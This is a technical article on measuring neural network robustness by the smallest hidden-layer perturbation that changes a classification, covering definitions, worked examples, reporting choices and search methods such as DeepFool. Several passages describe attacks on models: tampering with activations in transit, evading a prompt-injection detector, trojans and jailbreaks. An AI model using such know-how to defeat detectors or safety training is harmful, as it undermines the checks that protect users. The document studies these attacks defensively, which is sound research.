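# Measuring neural network robustness by the smallest hidden-layer perturbation that changes a classification

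## What the smallest hidden-layer perturbation is and why it is measured

The smallest hidden-layer perturbation of a neural network is the smallest change to the values computed by one of its hidden layers that makes the network assign the same input to a different class. Researchers use its size as a measure of robustness, meaning how much disturbance a classification withstands before it changes. The more familiar measure of this kind is based on changes to the input instead, such as changes to the pixels of an image.

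### Layers, logits and decision boundaries

A neural network classifier is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, combines them using weights fixed in training, and usually passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The number a unit outputs for a given input is its activation, and a layer's activations together form a vector. The final layer outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit.

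The logit gap is the predicted class's logit minus a rival class's logit. The prediction stands while the gap is positive. When the gap reaches zero, the two classes tie, and any further decrease changes the prediction to the rival class, which is called a flip. The decision boundary is the set of points where two classes tie for the highest logit.

Interest in the distance to that boundary grew out of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies them. The size of the change is usually measured with one of two norms. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. If 100 numbers each move by 0.1, the L2 norm of the change is 1 and the L∞ norm is 0.1. A limit on the L∞ norm therefore allows many small changes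 at once, while a limit on the L2 norm restricts their combined size. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats both the norm and the radius within which the prediction has to hold as part of any statement about robustness.

### The definition

Cut the network at layer l. The front part F turns an input x into that layer's activations, h = F(x), and the back part B turns those activations into logits. The hidden-layer distance for x at layer l is then

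d(x, l) = min ‖δ‖ such that B(h + δ) ranks a different class highest than B(h) does.

Here δ is a vector with one entry for each unit in the layer. Strictly, the smallest δ only reaches the decision boundary, where the classes tie, and an arbitrarily small extra step changes the classification. With more than two classes, the size of δ is the distance to the nearest boundary with any other class. That class may not have the second-highest logit, because one class's logit may respond much more strongly to the activations than another's.

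The definition depends only on how the back part of the network responds to the activations h + δ, whether or not any input can produce them.

When l = 0, h = x and the formula gives the input distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, defined a classifier's robustness at a point as this distance and presented an algorithm to estimate it. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, extended the definition to hidden layers, reasoning that the activations of any layer are the input to the layers after it. When the cut falls after the logits, the L2 distance is the smallest logit gap divided by √2, which can be computed without a search. At the layers in between, the exact distance is hard to compute because the back part is nonlinear and its boundary is usually curved.

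The literature has no settled name for this quantity. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, calls it the hidden margin and complains that authors use "margin" for the input distance, the hidden-layer distance and the logit gap. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) calls it the "latent robustness radius" and measures it for a detector of prompt injections, which are instructions that someone has planted in text a language model will read. The detector takes the dot product of a hidden activation vector and a fixed unit vector, and raises an alarm when this score reaches a threshold. Because the boundary is flat, the radius is the threshold minus the score.

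### A toy network

One example small enough to check by hand is a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two classes, A and B. Its first layer applies the ReLU to each input, giving the activations h₁ and h₂. Its second layer outputs h₁ as the logit for A and h₂ as the logit for B.

For the input (3, 1), both numbers are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged and the activations are h = (3, 1). The logit gap is h₁ − h₂ = 2, and the network predicts A.

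To flip the classification, a change δ = (δ₁, δ₂) must lower the gap h₁ − h₂ by 2. Changing only the first unit, with δ = (−2, 0), requires a change of length 2. Changing both units, with δ = (−1, +1), also closes the gap, and its length is only √2, about 1.41. This change leads to (2, 2), where the logits tie. No shorter change can close the gap, because a change of L2 length r lowers h₁ − h₂ by at most r√2, and only when it points directly toward the boundary. The hidden-layer distance is therefore 2/√2 ≈ 1.41.

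That calculation divides the logit gap by the length of the gap's gradient. The gradient is the vector of rates at which the gap changes with each activation, here (1, −1). The result is exact because the back part of the toy network is linear. In the L∞ norm, the distance is 1, reached at the same point, because neither activation moves by more than 1.

The input distance is also 1.41 because the front part copies the input. In a trained network, the front part stretches some changes and shrinks others, so the two distances generally differ.

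### Quantities that resemble it

Perturbing the weights differs from perturbing a hidden layer because a weight change affects every input, whereas δ applies to one input at one layer. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) derives the smallest weight change that produces a chosen output. In the toy network, changing the second layer's weights by an L2 norm of about 0.45 is enough to make the classes tie on (3, 1). This figure measures a change in weights, so it is not comparable with the 1.41 for δ.

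Random noise measures a network's robustness to typical rather than worst-case disturbances. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026), for example, estimates a bound on a network's error that holds with high probability when its input values shift. In the toy network, a change of length 1.5 in a random direction flips the classification only about 11% of the time, although a change of length 1.41 in a well-chosen direction is enough. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, 2015) gives a theoretical account of why random-noise and worst-case robustness diverge in high dimensions.

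The word "latent" also causes confusion. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, perturb the latent space of a generative model, a separate network that turns short codes into images, and feed the resulting images to the classifier. This changes the classifier's activations only through its input.

*Beyond Confidence* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more closely related measure, the "token constraint bound", for language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) much as a classifier predicts a class. The paper describes the bound as a safety margin around the model's last hidden activations. The formula limits how far the whole set of next-token probabilities moves, to a first-order approximation, whether or not the top token changes. Over 309 varied prompts,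 the bound had a correlation of −0.40 with the logit gap between the two leading tokens, so it tended to be larger where the gap was smaller. One would expect the distance to a change in the top token to increase with the gap. The correlation was positive, at 0.62, only on 360 prompts chosen for high confidence. A reader therefore has to check which change a paper's "safety margin" measures the distance to.

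### Four reasons for measuring it

People measure the hidden-layer distance for four reasons, and a result that is adequate for one can be nearly useless for another.

**Someone can alter the activations.** In split computing, a phone or sensor runs the front part of a network and sends the activations to a server, which runs the back part, so the cut in the definition is a real communication link. *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing* (2023) considers an attacker who makes small changes to the activations in transit. The attacker in *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) first records activations in transit, then learns to generate substitutes that the server misclassifies with high enough confidence to pass checks based on a confidence threshold. Anyone who runs a model with published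 weights can also edit its activations. *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for language models, counts both these edits and changes to the weights as tampering.

For this purpose, the distance itself matters, whether or not any input could have produced the altered activations. A search that finds a flip at size 1.41 proves that 1.41 is enough for the attacker, which gives an upper bound on the smallest perturbation. A safety claim needs a lower bound, a proof that nothing smaller works. *Beyond Over-Refusal* can give such a proof for each detector because the boundary is flat, but its radius applies to harmless text that an attacker pushes into a false alarm. An injection that an attacker pushes past the detector would need a separate radius.

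A large hidden-layer distance also gives weak protection unless the attacker has some reason to keep the change small. An attacker on a monitored connection plausibly has one, but somebody who has downloaded the whole model can make the change as large as they like.

The size of the smallest hidden-layer perturbation is used as a proxy for robustness to altered inputs. Most attackers can change only the input, but any such change has to act through the network's activations. *One Neuron to Fool Them All* (2020) starts from this observation. It measures the smallest change to a single unit's output that causes a misclassification, and proposes that such values capture a model's inherent robustness, beyond its resistance to particular attacks. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) gave some earlier support for the connection. It found that hidden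 layers remained highly vulnerable even after adversarial training, in which a network learns to resist inputs altered to cause errors by training on them. It also used that weakness to construct an input attack that performed about as well as a standard one.

It is safer to infer a large input distance from a large hidden-layer distance than a small one from a small one. If the front part of the network stretches any change by at most a factor K, an input change of size r moves the activations by at most Kr, so the input distance must be at least the hidden-layer distance divided by K. A small hidden-layer distance does not guarantee a small input distance, because the front part may shrink every input change that would have pushed the activations toward the nearby boundary.

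Using the hidden-layer distance in place of the input distance therefore needs to be tested by measuring both on the same inputs. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) describes such a test for the logit gap. It calls a model margin-consistent if ranking inputs by logit gap gives the same order as ranking them by input distance. It scores the agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for reversed order to 1 for identical order. The same test can be used with the hidden-layer distance instead of the logit gap.

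**The distance is used to estimate how accurate a network will be on unseen data.** A network can classify its training data almost perfectly and still do badly on new examples. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) compares three image classifiers that all had training accuracy close to 100% but had test accuracies of 55.2%, 70.6% and 85.1%. The paper estimates distances for the training images at several layers and rescales them for comparison. The network with the highest test accuracy had larger distances at the hidden layers than the one with the lowest, but slightly smaller distances at the input, which is a reason to measure distances inside the network.

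This evidence is statistical. A single network's distance predicts nothing by itself, so the claim has to be tested across a population of networks, by checking whether the distances predict accuracy for networks that were not used to fit the prediction. The individual distances need not be exact, because an estimate that was 20% too high for every network would still rank them correctly. Later work has made the relationship look less dependable. Mouton found that in many cases large distances were not strongly associated with low test error.

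This distance is a proxy for failures that no known input triggers. Developers can search only a tiny share of possible inputs, so they may miss a trojan (a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off) or an untried style of jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training). Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, hypothesised that such failures are easier to provoke by altering activations than by searching for the input. They therefore trained models to withstand altered activations, and stated that they were not trying to defend against an attacker with access to the activations.

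Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, separate the same two motives, asking about direct tampering and about unforeseen attacks through the input. Because nobody can test a method against unknown attacks, they held back a set of known input attacks as substitutes and checked whether success at tampering predicted success with those attacks. They compared attack success rates, so the test does not directly validate the smallest distance as a measure, but a distance used for this purpose would have to pass a similar test.

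Casper and colleagues point out that real inputs generally cannot produce every possible activation vector. They consider this an advantage for training, because training on hidden-layer perturbations can cover failures that a search over inputs has missed. When judging a particular model, however, a small hidden-layer perturbation that changes the classification may not correspond to any failure that a real input could cause.

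## Deciding what may be changed and what counts as a flip

For the input (3, 1), the toy network's smallest perturbation has size 2 if only one unit may change. If both may change, its size is 1.41 in the L2 norm and 1 in the L∞ norm. All three figures are correct, so anyone measuring a real network has to decide beforehand which activations may change, what values they may take, how to measure the change and which new classifications count as a flip.

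### One unit, a group or the whole layer

An attacker who intercepts activations on their way to a server can alter all of them, so the relevant distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that flips the classification when every unit in the layer may change. Changing one unit at a time is useful for finding out which units a classification depends on.

Grouping units makes most sense in convolutional layers, where the units that apply the same filter at different positions in an image form a channel. The first layer of the basic convolutional network that Jiang and colleagues trained has 192 channels of 256 units each. Changing one of the layer's 49,152 units affects one feature at one position, while changing a channel affects that feature across the image. In a transformer, the experimenter also has to choose which tokens' activations may change. The section on language models covers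 that choice.

Allowing more units to change can only lower the distance or leave it the same, because the extra units can stay unchanged.

### Measuring one unit at a time

Suri and Evans, in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, define the sensitivity of unit i on input x as

Δ(i, x) = the smallest |δ| such that adding δ to the output of unit i causes a misclassification.

The name is easy to misread because a high Δ means the unit is *less* sensitive. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019) uses the same term for a different quantity, calculated from a unit's outputs on an ordinary input and its adversarial version.

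Suri and Evans measured Δ at the last hidden layer, where a formula gives the answer. Let y be the input's class, ŷ a rival class and W[i, c] the weight from unit i to the logit of class c. Then

Δ(i, x) = (logit of y − logit of ŷ) / (W[i, ŷ] − W[i, y]).

The numerator is the logit gap, and the denominator is the amount by which the gap shrinks when the activation rises by 1. A negative result means the activation has to fall. In the toy network, the formula gives −2 for the first unit and +2 for the second. If there are several rival classes, the result with the smallest absolute value is the one that counts under the definition.

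Suri and Evans tested whether Δ is related to attacks on the input, using VGG-19 networks trained on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) and ResNet-50 networks trained on the much larger ImageNet. For each dataset, they compared a standard network with two adversarially trained ones, one against L2 changes and one against L∞ changes. They also trained a CIFAR-10 network with a penalty that discourages reliance on any single unit.

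For every image, they ranked the last-layer units from lowest Δ to highest. They then picked a unit and searched for a small change to the image that would bring the network's output close to what moving that unit alone by Δ would produce. In the 16-unit version, they ran this attack separately on each of the 16 lowest-ranked units and counted a success if any run worked. They compared this attack with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that repeatedly adjusts the image to increase the network's error. The limits on the size of the image change were 0.5 (L2) and 8/255 (L∞) for CIFAR-10, and 3.0 (L2) and 4/255 (L∞) for ImageNet.

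Attack success rates, in percent:

| Network | Accuracy | L2: PGD | L2: 1 unit | L2: 16 units | L∞: PGD | L∞: 1 unit | L∞: 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 93.0 | 97.8 | 33.0 | 97.7 | 99.9 | 34.1 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 | 86.7 | 34.8 | 9.4 | 31.8 | 71.2 | 13.3 | 66.7 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ | 78.3 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 33.1 | 50.7 | 15.7 | 47.9 |
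| CIFAR-10, single-unit penalty | 92.9 | 40.8 | 15.1 | 45.5 | 49.5 | 27.4 | 66.9 |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.1 | 99.9 | 96.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.1 | 100 |
| ImageNet, trained against L2 | 57.9 | 58.3 | 30.4 | 47.3 | 66.5 | 34.9 | 52.4 |
| ImageNet, trained against L∞ | 62.4 | 85.8 | 53.3 | 74.3 | 62.3 | 31.9 | 48.6 |

Within the adversarially trained networks, the attack succeeded less often as Δ rose, over roughly the first 400 of the 512 units ranked by Δ. The pattern did not hold for the remaining units, because they barely vary across the dataset and no input is likely to move them by Δ.

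Δ was a poor guide to differences between networks. After scaling, the standard CIFAR-10 network and an adversarially trained one had similar distributions of Δ, although PGD was far more successful against the standard network. Nearly all units in the penalty-trained network had a high Δ. Suri and Evans judged this network more robust to L∞ changes than the one trained against such changes, because PGD succeeded on 49.5% of images against the penalty-trained network and 50.7% against the other. But their own 16-unit attack succeeded more often against the penalty-trained network (66.9%) than against the other (47.9%). The penalty did make the network much harder to attack than the standard one.

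A low Δ also doesn't mean that a unit is faulty and can simply be removed. To test this, Suri and Evans ranked units by their average Δ over the training images. Removing the most sensitive 20% lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3, while removing the units with high Δ, nearly half of the total, made almost no difference.

A single-unit measure also doesn't capture the effect of moving many units together. Suppose two networks each have a linear back part with 512 units and a logit gap of 4. In the first, each unit changes the gap at a rate of 0.1, so a single unit has to move by 40 to flip the classification. If all 512 move together, 0.078 each is enough, and the L2 norm of that change is 1.77. In the second, one unit has a rate of 2.26 and the others have no effect, so the single-unit and whole-layer distances are both 1.77. The first network looks more than 22 times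 as robust when measured by the smallest Δ, but an attacker who can alter the whole layer needs a change of the same L2 length in both. Changes to an input usually move many units at once, so the same problem arises when Δ is used as a proxy for robustness to altered inputs. Penalizing a network for relying on single units could push it toward the first pattern, raising Δ without raising the whole-layer distance.

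### Before or after the ReLU

If the perturbation is applied after the ReLU, the smallest one that changes the classification may make some activations negative, which the ReLU never outputs. Suppose class A's logit is h₁ + 2h₂, class B's logit is always 2, and the activations are (3, 0.5). The nearest point where the logits are equal is (2.6, −0.3), at a distance of 0.89. If the search allows only non-negative activations, the nearest such point is (2, 0), and the distance rises to 1.12.

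Cutting before the ReLU avoids the problem, because the ReLU then removes any negative values before they reach the next layer. It can also make the measured distance larger. A unit with a value of −5 before the ReLU outputs 0, and raising its output to 1 takes a change of 6 before the ReLU but only 1 after it. The ReLU never increases the difference between two values, so the measured distance is at least as large before it as after it, even when the search after the ReLU excludes negative activations.

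If the attacker tampers with a communication link, the layer to perturb is the one whose output is sent over that link. Whether to allow negative values then depends on whether the server rejects them, which is an easy check to add. If the distance is a proxy for robustness to altered inputs, it makes sense to exclude negative values when the layer cannot output them, just as input attacks usually keep pixels within their valid range. This still leaves many activation vectors that no input can produce.

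The range of possible activations can also be used to check published results. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, studied a bird classifier with a layer of 312 units, each trained to represent an attribute such as beak shape and limited to values between 0 and 1. Two activation vectors in that range can be at most √312 ≈ 17.7 apart. Sridhar reports that a training method increased the smallest L2 perturbation from 0.46 to over 4,200, but the larger figure cannot be a distance in the hidden layer. The network was still 61.6% accurate over 15 species, so it put some images in different classes. The line between the activations of two such images must cross a decision boundary, and that line is at most 17.7 long. The paper also says that accuracy fell by only about two points, but that result is for a milder version of the training, for which the reported perturbation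 was 14.3.

The same reasoning works for any layer: an example's distance cannot exceed its distance to the nearest example with a different prediction.

### L2, L∞ or the number of units

The L∞ norm suits errors that can affect every unit but have a fixed maximum size, such as those from rounding activations before sending them. The L2 norm is a reasonable default when the total change matters, however it is spread across units. The number of changed units, often called the L0 norm, suits faults or edits that affect only a few units.

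The count needs an additional limit at a ReLU layer, because activations there have no upper bound. With a linear back part, raising one suitably connected unit far enough will usually flip the classification, so without the limit nearly every example would have a distance of 1 unit.

Ranking networks by robustness may give a different order in one norm than in another. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a model robust to small changes spread across an input may be considerably weaker against changes to a few of the input's values. L2 and L∞ distances also depend on the scale of the activations, so comparing networks requires the adjustments described in the section on scaling.

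### Any other class or a chosen one

An untargeted flip changes the classification to any other class, and a targeted flip changes it to a chosen one. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give malware detection as a case where only one direction may matter, because a defender worries about malicious programs that pass as harmless and may not care about the reverse.

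The untargeted distance is the smallest of the targeted distances. The ratio between targeted and untargeted distances varies too much between models for a fixed conversion factor. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) measured both distances for perturbations to the inputs of six image classifiers. The median targeted L2 distance was between about 1.4 and 5.7 times the median untargeted one. A standard ResNet-50 had a median targeted distance of 0.40 and a median untargeted distance of 0.13. A network trained with a defence called logit pairing had medians of 0.51 and 0.09, so it was more robust than the ResNet-50 to targeted flips but less robust to untargeted ones. This comparison is inexact because the logit-pairing network took smaller images.

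A targeted distance should also be reported with the rule for choosing the target. Jiang and colleagues used the class with the highest logit other than the true class, which may not be the closest. For example, if the back part is linear, a class B with a logit gap of 2 and a gradient of length 1 is at a distance of 2, while a class C with a gap of 3 and a gradient of length 3 is at a distance of 1, so C is closer although B has the higher logit. The report should also state whether the target only has to tie with the original class or has to outrank every class, because a third class may have the highest logit where those two tie.

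### Summarising over examples

Each example has its own distance, and a single average can hide the fragile ones. Here are ten invented distances for each of two networks:

| | Distances | Mean | Median | Quartiles | Flip below 0.5 | Flip below 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network P | 1.6, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3, 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 and 2.2 | 0% | 100% |
| Network Q | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 1.9, 2.1, 2.5, 3.5, 4.0, 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 and 3.5 | 40% | 70% |

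P and Q have the same mean and median, but a perturbation of size 0.5 can flip four of Q's examples and none of P's. The lower quartile shows this difference, as does the share of examples that flip below a stated size. That share is the most direct figure for someone who knows how large a disturbance to expect, but it depends heavily on the size chosen, and at size 3 Q looks more robust.

Real classifiers can also swap ranks when the perturbation size changes. Scionis and colleagues plotted the share of inputs each model still classified correctly at each perturbation size and found pairs of models whose curves crossed. When they varied the size used to rank 20 CIFAR-10 models by L2 robustness, 17 moved by at least five places. They propose ranking models by the area under the curve, which avoids choosing a size. But that area equals the mean distance, with misclassified inputs counted as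 zero, so P and Q would tie.

Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, argue for examining the whole distribution of distances, because two networks can have the same share of inputs that keep their class at one perturbation size but differ greatly in how much further those inputs could move before their class changes. They found that input distances for 11 of 12 standard digit classifiers were consistent with a log-normal distribution, whose long tail of large values pulls the mean above the median. The median can also be calculated when the search fails on fewer than half of the examples, by treating the missing distances as larger than any found.

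Sridhar averages the reciprocal of the distance, which gives fragile examples more weight. This separates P (0.51) from Q (2.30), but over 40% of Q's total comes from its smallest distance.

Jiang and colleagues predicted the difference between a network's training and test accuracy by summarising each layer with the median, the two quartiles and the two ends of the distribution, excluding outliers. On their CIFAR-10 convolutional networks, the adjusted R² (a measure of fit whose maximum is 1) was 0.94 with all five statistics and 0.73 with only the best one.

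### Misclassified examples

Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original input must be classified correctly. A misclassified example has a positive distance if a flip means any change of prediction, but a distance of zero if a flip means an error, because the network is already wrong.

Many studies leave out misclassified examples, which can raise a network's average distance when it fails on difficult ones. Suppose two networks classify the same 70 of 100 images correctly, each at a distance of 2.0. The first also gets 20 harder images right, at a distance of 0.2, while the second gets them wrong. Over correctly classified images, the mean distance is 1.6 for the first network and 2.0 for the second, even though the second does no better on any image. Counting each error as a distance of zero gives means of 1.44 and 1.40. Using only the images that both networks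 classify correctly gives equal means, but that set can change when another network is added to the comparison.

Bosman and colleagues kept only correctly classified images, and they acknowledge that the image set may therefore vary between networks. Jiang and colleagues dropped misclassified training images, partly because they wanted to take logarithms of the distances and misclassified images would have negative distances. Including those images with negative distances raised the adjusted R² slightly for two groups of networks (from 0.88 to 0.90 and from 0.91 to 0.93) and lowered it for a third (from 0.77 to 0.71).

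### The minimum specification

To reproduce a reported figure, another person needs to know:

- the network, its training method, its accuracy on the examples and the number of training runs, since robustness can vary greatly with the random seed used in training, as the title of *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) indicates;
- the exact cut, including whether it comes before or after the ReLU, and the tokens if the network is a transformer;
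- the units that may change and any limits on their values;
- the norm and any scaling of the activations;
- whether a flip means a change from the prediction or from the true label, and whether it may be to any class or only to a chosen one, with the rule for choosing it;
- the dataset, the number of examples, how the experimenter selected them and what happened to misclassified ones;
- the search method and its settings, the number of failed searches, and whether each distance is exact, an upper bound, a lower bound or an estimate;
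- the median, the quartiles and the share of examples that flip below a stated size.

A report of the measurement itself could be as short as this invented example: "We changed all 512 activations after the last ReLU, kept them non-negative and did not scale them. For each of the first 1,000 test images, we searched for the smallest L2 change that moved the classification from the true class to any other, counting the 62 misclassified images as zero. The search found a flip for each of the remaining 938 images, so all distances are upper bounds on the true minimum. The median distance was 1.3, the quartiles were 0.7 and 2.2, and 18% of images had distances below 0.5."

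## Finding the smallest perturbation

In most classifiers, the size of the smallest perturbation has an exact formula only at the last hidden layer. At an earlier layer, the experimenter can estimate the size quickly, search for a small perturbation that flips the classification, or prove that no perturbation below some size can flip it.

### The exact formula at the last hidden layer

A single linear layer turns the last hidden layer's activations into logits. Let i be the predicted class, j a rival class, and w_i and w_j the weights that produce their logits. A change δ alters the logit gap by (w_i − w_j) · δ, which is the sum over all units of the change in activation times the difference in weight. For a given length, δ lowers the gap most when it points directly against w_i − w_j. The L2 distance to a tie with class j is therefore

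d_j = (logit of i − logit of j) / ‖w_i − w_j‖.

The hidden-layer distance is the smallest d_j over all rival classes. A third class k cannot change the classification before the tie with j, because if k overtook i before then, d_k would be smaller than d_j.

The nearest class can differ from the runner-up. In the previous section's example, class C was half as far away as class B despite its larger logit gap, so checking only the runner-up would double the reported distance.

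Using another norm changes only the denominator. For the L∞ norm, the denominator is the sum of the absolute weight differences. If only one unit may change, it is the largest absolute weight difference. The formula places no limits on activation values, so if they must stay non-negative, it gives only a lower bound on the size of the smallest perturbation.

### The Taylor estimate at earlier layers

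At an earlier layer, the logit gap g is a nonlinear function of the activations. Close to h, it behaves almost linearly:

g(h + δ) ≈ g(h) + ∇g(h) · δ.

Here ∇g(h) is the gradient of the gap, which a backward pass through the back part computes. If the approximation were exact, the problem would be the same as at the last layer, with ∇g(h) in place of the weight difference. The shortest change that brings the right-hand side to zero is −g(h)∇g(h) / ‖∇g(h)‖², and its length is the Taylor estimate:

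g(h) / ‖∇g(h)‖.

As before, the experimenter calculates this for every rival class and keeps the smallest result. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) gives the same formula for the input distance, calls it the "linear robustness radius", and defines it only where the gradient is not zero.

The estimate can be too large. Let a be the activation of one unit, and suppose the gap is 2 − 2·max(0, a − 1). At a = 0, small changes to a don't affect the gap, so the gradient is zero and the estimate is infinite. But raising a to 2 reduces the gap to zero, so the true distance is 2.

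The estimate can also be too small. Suppose the gap is 1 − max(0, a) + 0.9·max(0, a − 0.5), and a = 0.1. The gap is 0.9 and falls at a rate of 1, so the estimated distance is 0.9. But above a = 0.5, a second unit in the next layer switches on and the gap falls at a rate of only 0.1. It reaches zero at a = 5.5, so the true distance is 5.4.

In general, the estimate is too large when the gap falls faster farther along the path, and too small when the fall levels off. Very small gradients also occur in trained networks. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) reports that they made a one-step gradient attack on the input much less effective at points away from the training data. (The section on language models covers flat regions around real activations.)

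### How large the errors are in practice

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, measured the error for input distances. Their 12-layer network distinguished ships from planes in CIFAR-10, using 200 numbers to summarise each image rather than its raw pixels. For each image, they used general-purpose optimisation software to find the closest point where the two classes tie. Different solvers almost always reached the same point, but one type of solver found a closer point for fewer than 5% of images.

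When the nearest tie was less than 0.01 away, the Taylor estimate was too small by a factor of about 2. At larger distances, the factor reached 20 or more.

The direction of the gradient was more useful than the estimated length. When Yousefzadeh and O'Leary moved along that direction until the classes tied, the distance averaged only 1.06 times the smallest distance found. This line search takes little computation because it needs only one gradient, and it ends at a point on the boundary. In 7% of cases, however, the line left the range of valid images before reaching a boundary. The angle between the gradient and the direction to the nearest tie also tended to increase with the distance to that tie.

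That network had a smooth activation function instead of the ReLU, and the Taylor estimate's errors on it were nearly all in one direction. Mouton found errors in both directions when he compared the estimate with a more careful search on 500 training images per network. His networks came from Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning (PGDL), a public benchmark of 550 image classifiers. At the input, the average estimate was too large for all ten networks in a group based on the VGG design. At the first convolutional layer of the same networks, it was far too large for some and far too small for others. For ten networks from another group, the estimate at that layer was consistently a little too small.

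In both groups, the estimate was accurate for images very close to the boundary and became less reliable farther away. An error that varies this much between networks can also change their order, so a comparison based on Taylor estimates needs a check against a search on at least some of the examples. (The section on whether larger distances go with better models covers whether more accurate distances predict test accuracy any better.)

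### DeepFool

DeepFool, the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, repeats the Taylor calculation as it moves. Starting from the original input, it works as follows:

1. At the current point, compute the logit gap to every rival class and the gradient of each gap.
2. Divide each gap by the length of its gradient, and choose the class with the smallest result.
3. Move to the point where the linear approximation predicts a tie with that class.
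4. If the classification has not changed, return to step 1.

The perturbation is the sum of all the moves. The process often ends almost exactly on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the perturbation by 1.02 to move the point across.

In the example with a true distance of 5.4, DeepFool's first move takes a from 0.1 to 1. There the gap is 0.45 and the slope is −0.1, so the second move covers the remaining 4.5 and reaches the boundary at a = 5.5. DeepFool corrects the Taylor estimate because it measures the slope again after the slope has changed. It cannot help in the example with a zero gradient, because it has no direction for its first move.

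DeepFool can also end at a boundary point farther from the start than necessary. Each step moves toward the boundary that appears closest to the current point, which may not be the one closest to the start. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the method as greedy and say it does not guarantee the smallest perturbation.

DeepFool's original tests suggested that its perturbations were close to the smallest possible. On one CIFAR-10 network, they averaged 2.3% of the length of the image vector, compared with 2.4% for another optimisation method. DeepFool took about one second per image, while the other method took more than 50. Later comparisons with stronger searches, described below, found larger errors in DeepFool's estimates of the minimum.

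### Adapting DeepFool to a hidden layer

To use DeepFool at a hidden layer, the experimenter runs the front part once to obtain h, then applies the algorithm to the back part with h as its input. Mouton did this with four changes:

- Each move covers only a fraction γ of the distance to the predicted tie. The original algorithm always covers all of it.
- If a move crosses the boundary, the next one can go back. The original stops at the first flip.
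- After each move, the algorithm resets any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value.
- The search ends when the distance from h changes by less than a chosen tolerance, when the remaining gap between the two leading logits grows, or after a maximum number of moves. It returns the point with the smallest remaining gap.

Smaller moves make the search slower but let the algorithm correct its direction more often. Mouton tested fractions of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on 500 images for each of ten networks. His baseline was a general-purpose optimiser that minimises the distance subject to the two classes being tied. With every fraction below 1, the algorithm found shorter average distances than the baseline did, and 0.25 gave the shortest.

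He then tested when the search could stop. Stopping at a tolerance of 0.001 took far fewer than 100 moves and gave almost the same distances as making all 100. With γ = 0.25, a tolerance of 0.01 was even faster and gave slightly smaller distances, but left larger gaps.

Those distances are smaller because the search stops short of the boundary, not because it found better solutions. With a linear back part and γ = 0.25, each move covers a quarter of the remaining distance, so the point approaches the boundary without crossing it. The search stops when a move falls below 0.01, and the point can then still be about 0.03 short of a tie. Mouton accepted this error because it was nearly the same for every network, so it should not change their ranking. Anyone reporting the distance itself should use a smaller tolerance and then push the point across the boundary.

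The tolerance also has to suit the scale of the activations. Mouton needed a smaller one for networks whose inputs ranged from 0 to 1, because the distances in those networks were about a tenth as large.

He ran these tests only at the input, to save computing time, so they don't show how close the search comes to the minimum at a hidden layer. The search space there can be much larger, since the largest convolutional layers in the benchmark had about 512,000 activations, compared with about 3,000 input values. Measuring 5,000 training images per network at the input and the first convolutional layer, with two values of γ, took about 14 days on one Nvidia A30 graphics processor, including about ten days for the hidden layer.

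The search takes much less computation if only a few directions are allowed. In *Input margins can predict generalization too*, Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) searched only the three to eight input directions in which the training data varied most. They removed the part of each gradient outside those directions before calculating the move, and the measurement took one or two minutes per network. A hidden-layer search can use the same method, but it finds the distance within the chosen directions, which is never smaller than the distance when every direction is allowed.

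### Minimum-norm attacks

DeepFool is a minimum-norm attack, a type of method that searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. These attacks were designed to perturb inputs, but they also work on activations if they are applied to the back part of the network instead of the whole network.

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) presents the FAB attack. FAB uses the same linear approximation as DeepFool, but also pulls each new point toward the original point. Once the classification changes, it steps back toward the original point and continues searching, so it can replace its first solution with a closer one. It works for the L1 (sum of absolute changes), L2 and L∞ norms.

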